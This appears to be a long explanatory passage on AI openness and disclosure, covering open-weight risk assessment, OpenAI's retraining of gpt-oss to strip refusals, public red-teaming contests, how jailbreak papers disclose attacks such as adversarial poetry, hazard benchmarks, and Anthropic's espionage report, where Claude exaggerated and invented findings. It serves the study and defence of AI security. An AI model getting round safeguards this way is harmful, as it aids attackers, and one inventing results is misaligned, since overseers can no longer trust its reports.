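Supporters of open weights want people outside the developer to study and adapt a model. Researchers can examine its inner workings and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Small companies can build on a model they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices. Users, rather than a few companies, can also decide what a model should refuse to do.

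These benefits have limits. Researchers who want to trace a model's biases to their source need the training data, which developers of open models often withhold. Open developers also see less of how people use their models, so they have less information for improving them.

Opponents of open weights point out that users can remove a model's safeguards and that the developer can't observe misuse or recall copies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines these risks and other ways to achieve the aims of openness. Hosted models also have imperfect safeguards, but their developers can repair them after release, while a developer that publishes weights has to judge the danger correctly beforehand.

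In its 2024 comments, OpenAI also suggested reducing the risk by preparing the people an attack would affect. If tests showed that a model posed severe risks, its developer could warn the operators of power or water systems, or give them early access, before releasing it widely. OpenAI compared this to the embargo on a software flaw. The comparison works best if defenders can finish preparing in a few months.

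### Marginal risk

Both sides can easily find alarming or reassuring examples. An open model may describe a dangerous virus accurately, but so may an encyclopedia. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, which is how much an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. They divide the assessment into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
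2. Estimate how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could counter the addition, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, including the one by Seger and colleagues, and found six incomplete. They stress that these six may still be right, but are insufficient to show that open models increase the danger.

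They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from software that searches for vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. This assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By 2026, some developers were allowing only vetted users to use their strongest models for finding flaws.

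Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of sexual images being made of real people without their consent. Such images existed before, but open models let people without any skill make them of anyone they choose, using an ordinary laptop. Since nobody can withdraw these models, Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against websites that distribute the images or specially adapted versions of the models.

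Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only threats someone has already thought of and doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits. A developer can therefore complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets people modify them. It had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2, though it had released models for images and speech. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, wrote more broadly that the company had not published any model's weights in that time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b was nearly as good at reasoning as o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models.

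Developers of open models had often reported how frequently a new model refused dangerous requests. Those figures describe the model as released, but attackers can retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI instead retrained its larger open-weight model to stop it refusing and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

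OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in its internal risk rules, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. It also asked whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model stayed below the High level in both biology and cybersecurity. In the company's own biology tests, it beat o3, a hosted model also below High, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference, and no model could complete a simulated attack on a network without help.

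OpenAI's assessment of whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the field changed during the work. The outside assessor SecureBio found that the retrained model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, appeared before OpenAI finished. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they were competitive with the retrained model in biology, so OpenAI decided that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. A model can therefore pass a test of marginal risk partly because other developers have already released comparable models.

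OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so the study probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. The study may also have understated the danger, because its training data was limited and its tools were fairly simple, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang saw a draft and unpublished details, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent, and made the final judgement itself.

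The test also produced knowledge that attackers could use. OpenAI described the retraining in general terms but withheld the retrained models. It judged that the benefit of openness about the process outweighed the small amount of help the description gave attackers.

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If criminals succeed in 40 of 1,000 attempts at some fraud, and each new open model adds six successes, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases they succeed 100 times. Developers therefore also need a limit on the total risk they will accept. OpenAI had faced the same problem when it compared each GPT-2 model with the previous one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm a model will do after others have modified it. It also notes that most evaluations still don't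 systematically compare models with existing tools.

### What outside researchers cannot see

OpenAI could run these tests because it had the weights. Researchers outside a company can usually only send requests to its closed models and read the answers, which is called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares this with two kinds of access that reveal more. White-box access lets researchers examine the weights and internal calculations and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access gives them information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

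Researchers who can see only a model's answers can try just a tiny fraction of possible requests and may miss rare failures. They can't tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked a request. They can't retrain the model to look for hidden abilities, or check whether a test's questions were already in its training data. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. In the library example, a tester could discover by asking questions that the chatbot gives away the endings of some new novels, but would need to know how staff run the filter to learn about Sunday nights.

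*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Such access lets researchers use the same methods on very different systems and observe how each system actually behaves, with less risk to the developer's secrets. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to state what access they had and to get more when the stakes justify it. A good result based on the system's answers alone is weaker evidence of safety than the same result from a full examination.

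Researchers could have deeper access without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

- Technical: researchers run their own analyses through an API that doesn't let them copy the weights.
- Physical: they work in a secure research environment, as some health researchers do with patient records.
- Legal: they accept binding terms, as auditors in other industries already do.

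Shevlane suggests that a researcher could also send the developer an analysis program and receive only the results. These arrangements would have let outsiders do much of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but on models OpenAI never published.

The developer would still choose whom to admit. OpenAI's academic programme for GPT-3 had tens of thousands of applicants in 2020, but it started with very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Shevlane proposes that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. That would help researchers whose questions a company would prefer to avoid, but those who test without permission would also need legal protection.

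## Public red-teaming events and security conferences, 2023 to 2026

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers usually decides which outsiders may test it. In August 2023, eight companies let people attending DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, test their models for a few days. Governments and nonprofits have since held several similar events. Each event produces a collection of attacks, and someone has to decide who may see it.

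### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

The nonprofits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran the Generative Red Team Challenge with AI Village, a DEF CON community for people interested in AI security. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House had announced the event in May. Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House's science office, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that this was the first public red-teaming assessment of such models.

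According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each contestant had 50 minutes to score points by completing tasks chosen from a list of 21. The tasks covered false claims, bias, privacy and security. The winners received a graphics card. A Michigan Public reporter watched one contestant get a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret (*What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*, 2023).

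The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, or about eight conversations per person. SeedAI had flown in 220 students from 18 states, so not all the contestants were professional hackers.

Within weeks of the challenge, the organisers published the totals and shared data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, as Crouse reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023). Humane Intelligence published its full findings in 2024, a few months before the next DEF CON, and put the conversations online as what it called a "semi-public" dataset. According to the report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), company, government and civil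 society partners reviewed the report before publication. Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, though they described their analysis as independent.

The dataset does not show which company's model produced each reply. It was reasonable not to rank the companies, because some had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete systems with extra filters. But people could not use the results to avoid a bad chatbot.

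The report's main finding was that the most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People who tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions may steer it towards a false answer that they would like to hear. In one exchange, a chatbot wrote about large iron ore reserves that Qatar does not have. Publishing this finding helps the public with almost no benefit to attackers. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the report, suggested in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

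### Flaw reports in 2024

The next event, Generative Red Team 2, was "less flashy and more procedural", according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Contestants had to write a report showing that a model did not behave as its developer claimed, whereas previously they had scored points for a single bad reply. A panel decided whether each report deserved a payment.

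Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with a separate filter called WildGuard. The organisers were joking when they told a packed session on 9 August 2024 that the hackers would find no flaws, because they had deliberately written claims about OLMo that it could not meet. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the perspective of the panel, which included Allen Institute staff.

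The panel judged whether the problem in each report mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted OLMo's documentation. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. Usually the report gave a single example of a known kind of failure instead of showing a systematic flaw. Participants with a background in software security were used to showing that an attack works once, which is enough to prove that a program has a vulnerability. But a language model's replies vary, and everyone expects some of them to be wrong. Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One harmful reply does not contradict the claim, because the developer expects one request in 20 to get through. If 30 out of 100 harmful requests of some kind get through, the developer has to change either the filter or the claim.

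Contestants can also make a weak case look strong by trying hundreds of prompts and reporting only the few that worked. The organisers' software logged every prompt and reply, so the panel could compare a report with everything its writer had tried, and in several cases the argument did not match the data.

During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Contestants then mass-produced jailbreaks at $50 each, so by the end of the day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel initially rejected his single prompts. The $50 payments helped, but he was frustrated again when the panel stopped paying for jailbreaks. He persisted, learned to show general failures, and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would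 have continued without the early small payments. They recommend rewarding single examples up to a limit, while designing the process around systematic failures.

The second lesson was that testers can show a model breaks its developer's promises only if the developer has said what the model is for. OLMo's documentation claimed that the model suited all common uses, which a policy researcher took to include legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and sometimes made it up. The Allen Institute then changed the documentation to rule out legal use. McGregor and colleagues call this denylisting, where a developer forbids uses after someone finds them unsafe. A developer could instead list the uses it has tested and treat all others as unsupported. That would give testers a clearer target, but few developers of general-purpose models want to claim so little.

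Testers also need to know which system they are attacking. While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than the panel had expected. Contestants could not see this, and many of their reports were unknowingly about the connection. Testers of a commercial chatbot can have the same problem.

Reviewing the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review, and some required help from a lawyer or someone who could identify a chemical. The panel wanted a template for reports and a public database of accepted ones, partly because contestants had few examples to learn from. It did not settle how much of a report a developer should publish, or when.

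CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for best single submission, also describes the aim as finding major flaws rather than isolated jailbreaks. Far fewer people took part than in the 2023 contest, and the results were less dramatic. But the public learned which model had failed and how its documentation had changed, so anyone who had planned to use OLMo for legal advice could act on that information.

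### The Arlington exercise and its unpublished report

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was testing ways to measure AI risks in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In August 2024, Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that NIST and Humane Intelligence were recruiting volunteers. Any adult US resident could join the online round, and the best participants would go to a security conference in Arlington, Virginia.

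*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account. 457 people enrolled online in September and October, although a participant's blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, gives a figure above 500. They attacked three applications: a meal planner, a journey planner and one that discussed television programmes.

The organisers then chose the Arlington testers from the 30 highest scorers. Between 24 and 26 October, two teams attacked office software that four companies had submitted, including programs that answer questions about documents and one that makes videos. They looked for six kinds of risk from NIST's guide to generative AI (AI 600-1) and judged whether the guide was useful for this testing.

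The testers wrote a report, but it was never published, as *Wired* reported in August 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Wired* article, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards and thought some categories in the NIST guide were too vague to use. They tested systems from Meta, the AI platform Anote, the video company Synthesia and the security company Robust Intelligence. The Decoder counts about 40 participants, more than the organisers' account suggests.

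Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that the government withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies was already very difficult under President Biden. One participant suspected that officials disliked the report's connection with diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government now cared more about weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent agency, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

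All of this comes from *Wired*'s unnamed sources, so the reasons are less certain than the fact that the report is missing. A participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that it is missing, notes that it was due around January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions about the timing. If publishing was already difficult before the election, the change of government may be only part of the explanation. The explanations in The Decoder's summary do not include a concern that the report would help attackers, although it documented exploits that a cautious publisher might well have removed.

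The companies probably learned a good deal because their representatives attended, but other developers with similar products did not. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of testing, so officials and companies planning new exercises could have used the testers' criticisms of the NIST guide. Those criticisms contained no operational detail, and NIST could have published them separately.

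NIST published a report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, about a year after the tests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) covers seven applications from five organisations. It deals with the pilot's three everyday tasks, not with the office software tested in Arlington.

These tasks made openness much easier because a hidden ending stood in for private or dangerous information, as in the library chatbot example. NIST (2025) printed the full instructions to its testers, including those for making the television application reveal a plot twist. An application could also fail by refusing to share harmless information, so developers could not do well by blocking everything. But success at hiding endings does not prove that an application would protect a medical record, which more people would have a strong reason to steal. NIST also labelled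 the applications in its sample results only as A, B and C.

### Larger and more specialised competitions, 2024 to 2026

Humane Intelligence held a public red-teaming exercise in Singapore on 3 November 2024. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), the organisers thought most red teaming focused on Western concerns and missed harmful content specific to other cultures. Testers from nine countries looked for bias in their own languages. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise also supplied data for new tests, which Singapore's government is developing further.

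The US Defense Department had a similar plan for a trial of chatbots in military medicine. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that the department would turn the results into datasets for testing later products. Such a dataset stays useful longer than a news story about one bad reply, as long as developers don't get hold of the questions.

In 2025 the competitions moved on to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or buying things. The company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest from 8 March to 6 April. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded. The company paid $171,800 in prizes. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, which kept them from concentrating on well-known ones. Gray Swan could still identify the models after the contest.

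NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also worked with Gray Swan on a large competition for attacking agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions are a unique way to find out how well systems withstand determined attackers. A contestant with a month and a cash prize behaves more like a real attacker than a participant in the 50-minute sessions of 2023, and can learn from earlier failures.

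### Talks, workshops, demonstrations and system cards

Most people who follow AI security never see the data from red-teaming contests. They hear about weaknesses through a few other channels, each incomplete in its own way.

Conference speakers usually present a claim and the story behind it, and leave the evidence for later. Hackers at the opening session of Generative Red Team 2 heard what OLMo was supposed to do, but not how the organisers had connected its filter. Speakers can also reveal the most important fact early, as Ron Fouchier did in his 2011 talk on bird flu.

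A paper by Kennedy and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the Arlington conference in 2025, gives more of the method, including how they recruited testers and divided the work. It calls the results "scientifically significant" but does not give the number of successful attacks, and it identifies the partner in the Arlington exercise only as an undisclosed part of the US government. Readers could use the paper to organise their own event, but would learn almost nothing about the systems the testers attacked.

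A demonstration is persuasive because the audience sees an attack succeed, but it does not show how often the same attack fails. It can be safe if what the attacker obtains is harmless. The credit card number at DEF CON was a secret the organisers had set up as a task, so a reporter could watch the whole attack without anyone losing money.

System cards reach the widest audience, but the developer writes them. For GPT-4, OpenAI published examples of harmful behaviour that its red team had found, but did not release all the attacks. Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises and found that only three had specific examples in the public record. They found no standard for what a developer should disclose.

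Governments may receive much more information than the public. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the protections removed, and internal policy documents. Publishing all of this would help attackers, so the public has to trust the institute's judgement of OpenAI's safeguards, or at least that the institute would object if something were badly wrong.

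### Are public events theatre?

Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable but argue that presenting it as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". People with little time look for easy successes, so a crowd may find the same simple failure many times without looking for harder ones. A company can then truthfully say that thousands of hackers have tested its model, but customers learn little from this about the risks nobody tested.

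Organisers such as Kennedy and colleagues agree that red teaming is no "silver bullet", but they present public events as a way to correct for the weaknesses of tests inside companies. A company's own staff use its definition of harm and may share its blind spots. A public event can bring in people from many professions and cultures, and can help small companies that cannot afford a red team. McGregor and colleagues argue that unless citizens test AI systems, companies will in effect use the public as test subjects.

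This is a good reason to involve the public, but not evidence that the events make products safer. The OLMo contest offers the strongest evidence of that, because the Allen Institute changed its documentation during the event and hoped to improve later versions of the model. The evidence from the 2023 contest is weaker. CyberScoop's report on it found wide gaps in the models' safety systems, but a known gap may remain unfixed a year later.

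Counts of successful attacks are especially easy to misread. The British contest recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a success rate of 3.4%. The count can seem alarming without the number of attempts, while the rate can seem reassuring even though an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The real chance depends on the model, the task and the attacker's skill, which the overall rate averages together.

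A total also depends on what the judges count. In the NIST pilot, the first annotators to read the conversations recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, a rate of 29% excluding undecided cases. In the smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they recorded 49 and 218, a rate of 18%. Part of the difference may come from which conversations were in each set, but either rate alone would give a false impression of precision. The count of 139 methods from Arlington has a similar problem, since one tester might list five variations of an attack separately and another might count them as one.

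News stories tend to focus on individual tricks rather than statistics. Michigan Public opened its story with the contestant who obtained the credit card number, although Chowdhury thought ordinary conversations were the more important problem. Two stories are too few to show how the press as a whole changed the findings, but they show that readers could come away with quite different ideas of the same event.

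*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is the most detailed independent study of public red teaming. The research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance published it in 2025. The team interviewed 26 people, observed three public events, including the 2023 contest at DEF CON, and reviewed earlier research. Its independence is limited because the Alliance had helped host the DEF CON contest. Several of the quoted interviews date from the second half of 2023, before most of the later events.

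Singh and colleagues found that practitioners disagreed about what red teaming is. Some security professionals objected to using the term for fairness and ethics. One said his job was to tell a company that it needed a risk assessment, and had never been to attack models. In the military and in computer security, a red team may examine how an organisation makes decisions, while most AI red teams only write prompts. Prompts can reveal that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, for example, but not that the manager responsible ignored warnings about it.

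Singh and colleagues' main objection is that these events give the public little power. Companies invite people to test a system after building it, so participants can point out faults but have no say in whether the company should have built it, or for whom. The team wants developers to respond to the findings in a way that others can check, and to start from the harm people encounter in everyday life. They also think the events are educational, because people who have made a chatbot fail better understand when not to rely on it, though this benefit goes mostly to those who attend.

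*No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) proposes that companies send their full red-team results to a central body, along with a record of how they responded. The body would compare models and decide what to tell the public. This would address the worry that a detailed public report gives attackers a blueprint. After Arlington, the plan also needs a rule for when the central body must publish, because a government agency can have reasons for silence unrelated to safety. A short public summary of the Arlington results, released by a fixed date and without operational detail, would have told the public what kinds of failure the testers found and whether anyone was repairing them.

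## How much detail papers, benchmarks and threat reports print, 2023 to 2026

Contest organisers can agree with developers beforehand on what will happen to the results. Researchers who attack a commercial chatbot on their own usually have no such agreement, so they decide for themselves whom to tell and how much to print.

### Four papers on safeguard failures

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, found that models from nine companies answered harmful requests more often when the requests were in verse. The team kept its 20 hand-written poems private and printed a harmless one about a baker instead. According to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, the team contacted all the companies before publishing, and only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings.

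*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) released a database of attack features with prompt templates, and its researchers sent technical reports to four developers. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) left the harmful parts out of its printed templates, but its researchers gave OpenAI everything. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without notifying the companies, on the grounds that the general weakness was already public.

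| Paper | Developers told | What the public got | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti and colleagues | All nine, before publication | The method in outline, a harmless example, success rates for each named model | The 20 poems |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | Four, on 21 January 2026 | An attack database and prompt templates | The technical reports to developers |
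| *Involuntary In-Context Learning* | OpenAI, before publication | Overall figures, redacted templates, short extracts from replies | Full replies, available on request |
| *ADVERSA* | None | The general kinds of prompt that worked | Exact prompts, available on request |

*ADVERSA* withheld its exact prompts from the public because they could help attackers. If they were effective enough to withhold, they were also worth sending to the three companies, which could have used them to test a repair.

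Developers told of a weakness "before publication" could have had a day's notice or a year's. Those who received reports on 21 January had more than four months before *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* appeared in June, longer than Project Zero's 90 days. But the researchers were still discussing the weaknesses with the developers when they submitted the paper, and waiting protects users only if the developers release a fix. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls jailbreak findings "inherently complex to fix", and a June 2026 MLCommons post that Maple and colleagues cite is titled "The patch model is breaking". OpenAI's support staff thanked the cipher researchers and passed their report on. The team also emailed researchers at Anthropic, one of whom answered.

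Bisconti and colleagues withheld the poems but ranked 25 models by how often the poems worked. The ranking shows an attacker which models to try first, and also helps a company choose a chatbot for its customers. *Unvalidated Trust* instead keeps the key that matches results to companies in its restricted files.

### How often researchers report telling the developer

Researchers seldom mention telling developers about the weaknesses they find. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking or defending language software. None declared coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics. Disclosure was missing partly because many of the researchers had attacked models they trained themselves, or old ones such as Google's BERT. But those who tested newer commercial models didn't report any disclosure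 either.

In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, revised 2026), Happe and Cito examined 54 papers that each present an AI agent for breaking into computer systems. In nine of them, the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make the agent work, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's developer. The one team that found new conventional software flaws did report them to the vendors. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to treat bypassing a safeguard as a by-product of the work, too ordinary to report.

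Both surveys count only what researchers wrote, so they may miss some who told a developer without mentioning it. But a reader of those nine papers can't tell whether the developers heard of the problem.

Happe and Cito also counted what the 54 teams released:

- 21 published their code.
- Six printed prompts that an attacker could use, but not the full code.
- Four withheld the code for security reasons or restricted access to it.
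- 23 did not mention whether the code was available.

Of the 27 teams that released code or prompts, 19 acknowledged that others could misuse the work, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither. Teams that released material also more often offered defenders some kind of help. In this small sample, withholding code and prompts did not indicate greater care. Across all 54 papers, 31 teams acknowledged the danger of misuse, but only eight reported a specific measure against it, such as restricted access or advice on stopping AI-driven attacks.

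### What conferences require

Conferences can change these habits because researchers need somewhere to publish. In 2024 the leading security conferences recommended discussing ethics where relevant but did not require it. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) counted 839 security papers with no discussion of ethics.

The rules for 2026 were stricter. Happe and Cito compared six security conferences and found that all reserved the right to reject papers that break their ethics rules. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required an ethics section. USENIX also asked authors to identify the people affected, weigh harms against benefits, and list any harm they had not reduced. ACM CCS, another large security conference, follows the USENIX policy and warns authors that ethics board approval is neither strictly necessary nor always enough.

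In its call for papers for August 2027, USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, though one is "strongly encouraged". Reviewers still assess the ethics of the research and its implications, and can reject a paper on those grounds. The organisers expect most work to need little ethical analysis and want to concentrate on new or serious risks.

The same call still requires an appendix on open science, where authors explain how others can get their code and data. secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy* gives the strictest version of the USENIX rule, under which even an accepted paper loses its place if its authors do not share this material publicly and permanently. That is awkward when the main result is a jailbreak, because others need the attack itself to check the result. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* lists its attack database under "Responsible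 Data Sharing" and refers readers to its open-science appendix for the details.

USENIX Security 2026 told authors who could not share something to explain why in the appendix. The 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" as an acceptable reason. Authors should still give the material to reviewers if they can, and reviewers must keep it confidential. This lets reviewers check the attack before the conference accepts the paper.

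Lent and colleagues describe a dilemma from earlier work on security ethics. Suppose a reviewer works for a software company and reads a confidential manuscript about a severe flaw in her employer's product. If she tells her employer, she breaks the rules of peer review, but if she keeps quiet, she leaves users exposed. Authors can spare her this choice by telling the company about the flaw before they submit.

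Under the USENIX timetable, a researcher who told the developer about an attack on 25 August 2026, the first submission deadline, could ask for an embargo on the accepted paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027. That would give the developer 351 days, nearly four times Project Zero's 90-day limit. But authors may also post the paper online during review, so they largely decide how long the delay lasts.

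In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors about the broader effects of their work, and it later moved to a checklist. Authors use the checklist to report whether they have released their code and data and, separately, how they have protected any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. They may answer "no" on releasing code and data if they give a reason.

Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a harm without reducing it. They want conferences to ask specifically about the conditions of release, advice for defenders, and whether the authors reported any bypassed safeguards to the developer. An author could answer the last question in one sentence, and researchers surveying the papers would no longer have to guess when a paper doesn't mention it.

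### Measuring dangerous knowledge without printing it

Benchmarks sharpen the conflict between openness and caution because other people need the questions in order to use them. If a benchmark tested models by asking directly how to make a weapon, its answer key would be a weapons manual. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, released in 2024, instead uses multiple-choice questions about related knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This knowledge leads up to dangerous knowledge, resembles it or forms one component of it. Before release, the developers removed questions they considered too sensitive.

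The library could test its chatbot in the same way. To check whether the chatbot could say how a novel ends, staff could ask it which train the doctor caught, or who had a key to the greenhouse. A chatbot that answers most of these correctly has probably learned the whole book, but people who read the quiz don't learn who the murderer is. Before publishing the quiz, a librarian would remove any question or combination of questions that gives away the ending.

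A benchmark score based on proxy questions is only as good as the link between the proxy knowledge and the dangerous knowledge it stands in for. A model might answer every proxy question and still lack the dangerous knowledge, or a developer might make it forget the proxy material but not the dangerous knowledge. Filtering weakens the link further because it first removes the questions closest to the dangerous knowledge, which are the most informative.

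The alternative is to ask more direct questions and keep the test private, which also stops developers from training a model on the answers. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did worse on CAISI's private questions. The public scores may have overstated the model's ability, or CAISI's questions may have measured different skills. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the questions.

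Private scoring methods also make results harder to compare. Bisconti and colleagues put 1,200 standard MLCommons requests to their 25 models in ordinary prose and judged 8% of the replies unsafe, compared with 20% in the MLCommons figure they cite. They could not fully reproduce the MLCommons scoring method, so they could not assume that the two used the same standard. They suggest that their judges were more cautious about calling a reply unsafe. Differences between the models tested might also explain part of the gap.

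*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, is more optimistic about secrecy. The researchers told the developers first and withheld the full set of prompts and some of the code. They maintain that a clear description of their method keeps the work reproducible. Another team could follow the method with its own prompts, but if it got a different success rate, it would not know whether the first team had made a mistake or written better prompts.

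AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues for releasing results question by question in as much detail as possible. When a test's questions are hazardous, researchers could withhold them and publish each model's mark on each numbered question. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and notice a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass, but someone with access would still have to read that question to find out why.

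### The espionage report of November 2025

Companies that discover real attacks also have to decide how much to publish. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Over ten days, the company banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

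Anthropic published an account of the operation's stages and of how the attackers divided the work between people and AI. It also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work. But it published no indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations can look for on their own networks, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers.

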